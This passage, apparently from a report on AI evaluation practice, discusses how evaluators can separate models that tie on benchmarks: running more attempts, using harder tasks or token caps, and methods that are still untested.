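When a tie comes from too few attempts, the remedy is to run more. A hierarchical statistical model can estimate how much information those attempts add, and optstop can move attempts from settled results to uncertain ones. The published test of optstop is encouraging, but it checked whether scores stayed the same on public benchmarks, which is easier than keeping two close models in the right order.

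When models tie because the test items are too easy, the evaluator needs harder ones, such as the longer tasks METR has added. A tight token cap is a quicker substitute, as on AISI's hacking suite, but the resulting score differences partly reflect how efficiently each model uses tokens. A larger token budget makes this kind of tie worse because both models score even higher. It helps when models score equally badly because their attempts end too soon, and the AISI studies provide good evidence for this.

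Other practices have no published test of whether they separate tied models. AISI plans to run Zero Energy from two starting points but has not yet reported results. It is still developing ways to predict a model's score at a large budget from attempts with smaller budgets, which would make long tasks more practical to run. The network has no agreed method for comparing models that use different agent software. Any evidence about how well the classified American tests separate models is also secret.
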